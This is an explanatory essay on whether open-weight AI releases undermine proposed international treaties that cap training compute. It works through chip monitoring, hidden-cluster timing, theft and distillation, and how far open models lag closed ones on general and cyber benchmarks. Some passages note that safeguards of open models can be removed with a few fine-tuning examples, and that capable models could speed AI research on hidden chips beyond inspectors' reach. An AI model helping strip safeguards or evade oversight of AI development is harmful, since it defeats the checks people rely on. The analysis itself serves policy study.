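# Open-weight release rules under a treaty that caps training compute

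## What would a treaty that caps training compute control, and what is an open-weight model?

A treaty that caps training compute is an agreement between states to limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Several groups of researchers published drafts in 2025 because they feared that the most advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. No state has signed one. The drafts rely on monitoring computer chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones. An open-weight model is a trained model that anyone can download. Downloading it requires no training, so a capable model can move from one country to another without being noticed by people who monitor training. How much that matters depends on what the treaty limits and what the developer releases.

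One draft treaty that is more detailed than most is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely.

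### Weights, training and use

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. The largest models have trillions of weights. Their values come from training rather than from engineers' choices. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this an enormous number of times.

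Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text and other data. Post-training is further training, for instance to make the model follow instructions, write better code or refuse certain requests, and it usually costs far less than pre-training. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, which doesn't change its weights.

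The unit for all this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is the product of four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × fraction of that peak in use × seconds

An Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip that the MIRI draft uses as its reference, performs 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24.

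Most people use AI through a developer's service. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the customer sends questions and receives answers. The developer can therefore monitor what people ask, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Many AI companies already look for users who seem to be trying to make biological weapons, although Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether that monitoring is comprehensive.

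A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these powers. A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own chips, where the developer can't monitor it, and can post-train it, including to remove its refusals. The developer can later delete its own copy, but downloaded copies will keep working. A model is still open-weight if the developer keeps its training data and code secret.

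### Why the drafts count computation

A treaty on dangerous AI would ideally limit what a model can do, as Scher and colleagues say they would prefer, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Tests after training come too late if the aim is to prevent the model from existing. The treaty therefore limits computation as a stand-in for ability. A developer can estimate the computation in advance from the four quantities above, and an inspector who knows where the chips are can check the estimate.

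The chips are also unusually easy to trace. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how such treaties could be enforced, adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. It cites the research organisation Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. That is a good start for inspectors, but they would have to find the other 4.5 million by other means. China's emerging chip industry, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, also makes tracing a little harder.

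Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for a model's ability because researchers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computation, a trend called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year. If that held for three years after a treaty took effect, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, so the same cap would be 27 times looser in effect. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven by itself.

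This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. It would stop work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on better AI chips, and on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their case for it seems sound on its own terms. If research continued freely, states would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would bring smaller and more numerous groups of chips under inspection. States' ability to enforce a research ban is much less certain than their ability to count chips.

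### What the MIRI draft would limit

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model from before the treaty. The ceiling is lower mainly because the weights of many older models are already public. A developer needs permission to train a new model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not with less than 10^22 FLOP.

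Before a training run that requires permission can start, the state concerned must report it and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the code and data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must each approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, must hand over copies of the model on request, and must stop if the inspectors' monitoring reveals worrying abilities. The staff may also test the finished model to judge whether the thresholds need to change. None of the treaty's articles covers publishing the weights of a model trained under these rules.

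The draft's definitions close some loopholes. "Training run" covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and large automated searches over training settings, as long as they change the weights. The draft counts either the operations in the format actually used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. However, the technical staff may authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

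A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low by the standards of models that existed when MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its successor DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They count between 50 and 100 models above the cap as of mid-2025. They deliberately set the cap below the frontier to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. All three named models are open-weight, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train comparable models from scratch while the originals stayed available to download.

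Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are, so the draft requires states to declare every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to the chips, 80 gigabytes on each H100). Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their housings carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in one building. States would have 120 days to find such clusters and bring them into declared facilities, where inspectors could verify what the chips were doing. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for inference.

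The number 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many, and a cheat with an undeclared set of that size would need the two years calculated above to reach the banned level. But a set that small is far below the size anyone can reliably detect from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites detect data centres well down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which cooling equipment starts to look out of place on the building. They base this figure on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. A facility of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. By the MIRI draft's own figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days. To find a cluster of that size, the treaty would depend on sales records, informants and on-site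 inspections.

The memory limit would still let people run some large open-weight models on undeclared chips. A model of a trillion weights at one byte each needs about 1,000 gigabytes to load, plus some working space, which can fit under the 1,280-gigabyte limit. The draft would stop people from creating a large model on undeclared chips, but they could run a published model of this size without declaring anything. Scher and colleagues accepted this knowingly, at least in general terms. Their framework concentrates on training because controls on inference would be more invasive, and they judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They also warn that if a model able to cause a catastrophe through inference already exists, a treaty has to control inference too.

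### Who would decide

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, which could admit others. It would set policy and approve inspections of suspected sites, and it could call for sanctions. Any decision to act would require consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, here called the treaty body, would be an international organisation of inspectors and specialists under the Council. It would register chips, supervise permitted training, keep the list of approved techniques and propose changes to the thresholds. Its Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for four years, could change a FLOP threshold at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

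The United States and China could each veto anything the treaty body did. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where frontier development happens, and it is hard to imagine either country accepting less. If the drafters left out a rule on releasing weights, adding one later would presumably take an amendment. Only the Council can adopt amendments, though other parties may recommend them. At the outset, the United States and China could therefore write such a rule for everyone, and either could block it.

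### How high other drafts set the cap

The MIRI numbers are among the strictest proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four give a figure, while the others focus on verification methods and don't specify a level. The four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The last two also limit the speed of a computing facility, in FLOP per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100 H100s run at about 10^17 FLOP per second, and 100,000 run at about 10^20.

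| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | Limits on post-training | Limits on computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence for changes that increase capability | Licence from 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
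| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | None given | Licence from 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. Training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 or gpt-oss-120B would be illegal under the MIRI draft but lawful under the other three proposals, and under Miotti's and Aguirre's the model would be too small to require a licence. A higher cap would let developers lawfully train more capable models and, unless another rule prohibited it, publish their weights.

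### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No treaty of this kind is in force, and the United States and China have so far agreed to much less. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to launch a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, they added a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. The "super intelligence" in that title is President Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, not superintelligence in the MIRI draft's sense. The Chinese statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the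 term "AI".

By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Those disputes concern the hardware that the two countries would inspect together under a compute treaty.

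Scher and colleagues did not expect a treaty soon. They outlined a path in stages, starting with declarations and secure channels between officials and reaching negotiations over a training ban only in the third stage. The incident channel looks like a small piece of the early stages. But Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that Washington would resist regulation that stifled AI, though he granted that the risks needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). His position is a large obstacle for now, because every decision of the proposed Council would need American consent.

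By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposes outside evaluators embedded in each frontier company, then common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He does not define pacing as halting training, so his proposal is much less restrictive than the MIRI draft. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend.

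## How can an open release undo a cap on training compute?

Under the MIRI draft, a government that hid enough chips could still secretly train a model above the cap, but it would need a long time, and the other parties might find the chips before it finished. Much of the protection in a compute treaty comes from that delay. A government that downloads a published model skips the delay, because someone else has already done the training. The time saved ranges from a few days to years, depending on who trained the model and with how much computation.

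### How verification buys time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic analysis of pauses in AI development, offers a way to make this precise. Two countries agree to pause while one is ahead, and the follower then cheats. The leader notices after a detection delay, D, and needs a further period, ℓ, to respond by restarting its own work. T is the time the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Unless the agreed pause ends sooner, the leader keeps its lead only if

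D + ℓ < T

Inspections shorten D and contingency plans shorten ℓ. T depends heavily on how much computing power the follower can use in secret. It shrinks as chips accumulate, so the parties would have to react faster every year even if nobody released a model. If someone publishes the leader's best model, T falls to roughly the time a download takes, which is too short for any inspectorate to do its work.

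Without a release, cheating is risky as well as slow. A government that trained in a declared data centre would have to disguise the work as something permitted. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a test that uses a site's electricity use to detect training and catches most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93 per cent more computation.

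A developer who spreads the work across many small sites could still be caught. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a secret network of tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each one, and any of them might report it. Inspectors could also learn of hidden sites from firms that supply data centres with specialised equipment other than chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for buildings, partly because several small data centres can train a model together.

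Koopmanschap and Barten sort all such measures into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. Inspectors could succeed at all three and still miss a government that had downloaded a model trained with far more compute than the cap allows, because downloading a model doesn't involve moving any chips.

### A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips

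Suppose a party to the treaty has hidden 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about one megawatt. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would use the same type of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres are at least as large. Inspectors could easily miss it, so the cap's main protection is that the cluster is slow.

The assumptions of Scher and colleagues, 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, give the cluster's rate:

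1,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP per second

Suppose a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, before the treaty took effect. The hidden cluster would need about 3.2 years to perform that much training. If the company publishes the weights, the government can carry them to the cluster on an external drive and start adapting the model at once. Post-training with 10^23 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows, would take about 28 hours. The government would already be breaking the treaty by running an undeclared cluster, so it might well ignore that limit too. Ten times as much post-training would take 12 days.

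A government that fine-tunes an open-weight model may need far less compute than the treaty allows. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the evidence by an international panel, published in November 2025, notes that researchers have reversed the safeguards in open-weight models by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, so removing a model's refusals takes very little compute. The larger allowance matters for a government that wants to teach the model something new.

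The same arithmetic gives very different results for other sizes of cluster:

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Post-training at 10^23 FLOP | Training at 10^24 FLOP | Training at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

A government that hid 100,000 H100-equivalents could train the model itself in less than two weeks, so a release would save it very little. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of that size would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. An open release therefore does the most damage to a treaty whose inspectors have kept hidden clusters small. If inspectors have missed larger clusters, covert training is a bigger problem for the treaty than open weights.

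A cheat would also need longer than these times, which leave out breakdowns, failed attempts and the work of assembling training data. All three would delay a three-year run more than a 28-hour one.

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips, relies on a similar calculation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasters estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They think a secret military project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive advantage. In the scenario, companies keep their models inside monitored data centres, where guards search people for USB drives. Anyone can use the models as a service, but nobody can download them. If a company published a model's weights, the secret project could skip the years it would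 have spent reaching that level.

Nobody can take a model back once its weights are openly released. Hosting sites can delete it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for casual users. But a determined group can find a copy that someone else stored or posted elsewhere. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of countries that depend on foreign AI, advises those countries to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the hardware to run them, in case a download site closes. A treaty body that set its compute cap too high could lower it the following year, but it would have no comparable remedy if it wrongly allowed a release.

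### Which releases would matter

Closed legacy models are the most serious gap. The MIRI draft's limits on training apply to runs after it enters into force, so a company could publish a model it had trained earlier without violating them. Another government might object that Article I forbids parties to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI", but such vague wording would be more likely to start a dispute than to prevent a release. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using the legacy models that are already public. But developers can still withhold the closed ones, which would probably include the most capable models in existence when the treaty began.

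Models trained above the cap under an exemption should be easier to control, because the treaty body would know about each one before it existed and would supervise its training. The treaty body could make keeping the weights secret a condition of permission, but the draft's clause on exemptions doesn't include this condition. A model for self-driving cars would be of little use to a government seeking a general-purpose system, but a large model trained for safety evaluations could be as capable as any other.

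A release rule has the least effect on states outside the treaty. The draft restricts them indirectly. It presumes that parties will refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and any chips they rented from a party would be monitored. A non-party would have to train on chips it already owned or could make. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China halted, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. If that developer then published its model, every other country would catch up the same day, including those that had obeyed the cap.

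Someone might also publish a model from an illegal training run to make it usable. A hidden cluster can serve only a few users, and a government could not move a secret model onto its declared chips without explaining where it came from. If the weights appeared anonymously on the internet, the government's declared data centres could run them like any other public model, since the draft permits inference and directs inspectors to look mainly for forbidden training. The violation would have happened before the release, but the release would make the illegal model more useful. It would also alert inspectors that someone had probably cheated, though not who. A state seeking an advantage over its rivals would probably not give them the model, so a company or a group of researchers seems more likely to try this.

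The argument for restricting release is much weaker for models trained below the cap. Under the MIRI draft, any party may train a model with up to 10^24 FLOP if the inspectors approve, and it may keep the weights. A cheating party that downloads an equivalent model gets something it could have trained legally, and saves at most 12 days on its hidden cluster. It could then add another 10^24 FLOP of illegal post-training, which would take 12 more days and bring the total to twice the cap. But the cluster could have done all of this training from scratch in 23 days, so the weak point in that case is the hidden cluster rather than the open release.

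Two developments could change this. Algorithmic progress would make the lawful models that developers publish better each year, and new methods could get much more out of post-training. Scher and colleagues single out the second because it might come with little warning, and it would turn a harmless download into a useful starting point for cheating on the treaty.

A treaty with a high cap has more reason to restrict the release of lawful models than one with a low cap. Under the caps of 10^27 FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose, a lawful model could take this hidden cluster 32 years to train. Parties with enough declared chips could still train their own, but few countries have that many. Everyone else would gain a great deal from the release of such a model, even though it is lawful.

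### What a download does not supply

A government still needs chips to use a large model. The hidden cluster has enough memory for about sixty copies of a trillion-weight model, each of which can handle many requests at once. That might be plenty for a weapons laboratory or a hacking unit, but it would not meet the needs of a national economy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent. Most other countries could run a very large model only on a small scale.

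*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models are expensive to run and fine-tune. That should reassure people who worry about lone criminals, but it is less reassuring for those relying on a compute treaty, which exists largely because well-resourced governments don't trust one another.

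The file also leaves out the training data, the training code and the engineers' knowledge of what failed. Gomes argues that being able to run someone else's model does not give a country the ability to train, adapt or align one. He seems to overstate the difficulty of adapting a model, at least for simple changes, since he also cites an experiment in which researchers broke a commercial model's safeguards with ten examples for less than 20 cents. But he is right about training, and this limits what a single release can do. The hidden cluster would need 32 years to train a successor with ten times the computation of the 10^26 FLOP model, so the cap would still block that step unless someone published the successor too.

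A model that is good at AI research could get round this limit. Scher and colleagues warn that AI that can automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for a shortage of chips. Their draft treaty bans research into such algorithms and would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and protecting whistleblowers. But sixty copies of a published model could do this research on an undeclared cluster with few human colleagues, so inspectors would have few people to interview. The draft permits inference partly because the models of August 2025 seemed too weak for this to matter. That may no longer be true if Amodei is right about AI speeding up its own development.

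### Would a capable state steal the model anyway?

A government able to hide 1,000 chips from inspectors might also be able to steal the weights of a closed model. If so, a ban on publishing weights would only inconvenience honest developers. Theft is a real threat, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. It also warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that if AI advanced rapidly, companies would have to start investing immediately to protect weights adequately.

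The necessary precautions go well beyond ordinary office security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the US National Security Agency changed its rules after Edward Snowden leaked its documents. Two authorised people must now approve high-risk tasks, and the agency monitors its staff for unusual behaviour. Few commercial laboratories could easily copy these measures.

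The objection is serious for the United States and China, which have the strongest intelligence services and the most to gain. If either could steal the other's best weights at will, a ban on publishing them would do little to hold it back. But a release would give most other governments a model they had little chance of stealing. Theft can also fail, and if the victim discovers it, the other parties can respond to it as a violation, whereas a government that downloads a public file has done nothing they can punish.

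A government could also copy a closed model without breaking in, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. This also takes training compute, so a small hidden cluster would limit how much distillation a government could do. The developer might also notice and close the account.

The theft objection is therefore a strong argument for guarding closed weights, but only a partial argument against restricting release. Scher and Thiergart list protection against theft among the measures governments should begin early. A treaty could help by keeping the most capable models in a few inspected buildings. But the MIRI draft also creates a new target for thieves, because it requires developers to give the treaty body copies of their models on request.

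Plan A goes further and would limit data connections so tightly that smuggling out a model's weights would take decades. This is a demanding standard, because sending a one-terabyte file over twenty years takes an average of only 13 kilobits per second, or about 260 words of plain text each second. A data centre that served the public would send out far more than that, so its operators would have to inspect the traffic as well as restrict it. Even perfect inspection and restriction would not help if the model's owner chose to publish the file.

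## How close are open-weight models to the frontier?

A government that downloads an open-weight model gets only what a developer has chosen to publish, which is usually a little behind the best closed model. Most estimates from 2026 put this capability lag between two and seven months. Tests with secret questions suggest it may be longer.

### The leading open models

The highest-scoring open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58,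 and no open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion weights. Even stored at half a byte each, they would exceed the MIRI draft's memory limit for undeclared chips. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, came out on 1 December and has 1.1 trillion weights, which would just fit within the limit at one byte each.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many open models, including an earlier one from most of the leading developers:

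| Developer | Country | Leading open model, late 2026 | Earlier open model | Training compute of the earlier model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | GLM-5.3 | GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
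| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 4 | Mixtral 8x22B | 2.3 × 10^24 (speculative) |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | None listed | None listed |

All five estimates are above the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP and below the next lowest cap, 10^25. The newer models probably took more compute. One of them, Ergo, uses 55 billion of its weights for each token (a fragment of text). Training takes about six FLOP per active weight per token, so Ergo would have passed 10^24 FLOP after about three trillion tokens, which is not much text for a model of its size.

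### The lag in general ability

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the days from when a closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Ergo was 175 days behind. DeepSeek-R1, which drew attention in January 2025, had been 130 days behind.

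These figures slightly understate how far open models trail, because each one measures a developer's lag when it was smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 368, compared with Kimi's 337.

Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months in its previous study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

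Their test for catching up is lenient. They repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. An open model passed if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. The open models trailed by eight points on average, and Epoch AI finds the closed frontier has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

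Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at 4.4 months using a different kind of evidence, the length of the tasks that models can complete. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures a task's length by how long skilled humans take to complete it.

### The lag in hacking

Governments have studied cyber ability most closely. In its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

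Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest could be done by a technically minded beginner, and the hardest require skills that take an expert over ten years to learn. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

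AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to plan a long task.

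In the same month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
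| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model gained full control | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The assessment was preliminary and does not estimate these gaps in months. Relying on an average lag can still be misleading, because a model can be close behind on most tasks but unable to do the most dangerous one.

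The gap in cyberattack capability didn't last long. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, concluded that it was also strong at building such attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion. In an experiment summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

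An open-weight model may do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview but do it less well. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

### Why the estimates differ

Evidence is mixed on whether open models are further behind on hacking than on other tasks. Epoch AI's figures suggest they are. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in cyber ability.

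Some of the variation comes from what developers choose to teach their models. Moonshot says it cut hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's rank on a general index is therefore a poor guide to how well it can hack. Open models are also weak in vision, and were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

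The measured lag seems to depend even more on whether developers can see the test in advance. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively than closed developers do. If so, the headline figures of two to four months understate the lag, and private tests are a better guide to the capabilities a government would get by downloading an open model.

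The length of the task may matter too. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that open models generalise less well than closed ones, which could explain the wider gap on AISI's simulated networks. This is plausible, but it rests on few tests and comes from a competitor of open-model developers.

The choice of scoring rule can change whether open models appear ahead of closed ones. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a benchmark in which models turn reports of cyberattacks into rules for detecting them. On the first stage, the typical open model led the typical closed model by 0.63 to 0.43 under the original scoring but trailed by 0.63 to 0.70 under the new scoring. The best open and closed models were almost level at every stage.

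Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to judge models from several years by one fixed set. An old test that both open-weight and frontier models now pass would show no gap between them.

All these methods also leave out closed models that only their developers can use. Raschka and Epoch AI point out that developers may have reached a given level earlier in private. Open-weight models therefore lag further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale, but outsiders can't measure how much further.

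### How open developers keep up

Chinese developers stay this close to the frontier despite having far less hardware than American ones. One reason is that algorithmic progress lets a follower reach the same capability with less computation than a pioneer. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 and speculatively estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about an eleventh of that computation. The difference between the two scores is smaller than the uncertainty in either.

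Open developers can also build on one another's work, because they publish their weights and often describe their methods. Hugging Face counts more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training. GLM-5.3 started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai said in its announcement that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). In its announcement of K3.1 Pro, Kimi describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computation spent on post-training. Developers can therefore improve an open model several times a year without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage.

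The most disputed reason is distillation, or training on a better model's answers. A model trained this way may have gaps in what it learns. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks. That would make sense if the closed models had refused to answer questions about hacking, since Kimi K3 would have had few answers to learn from.

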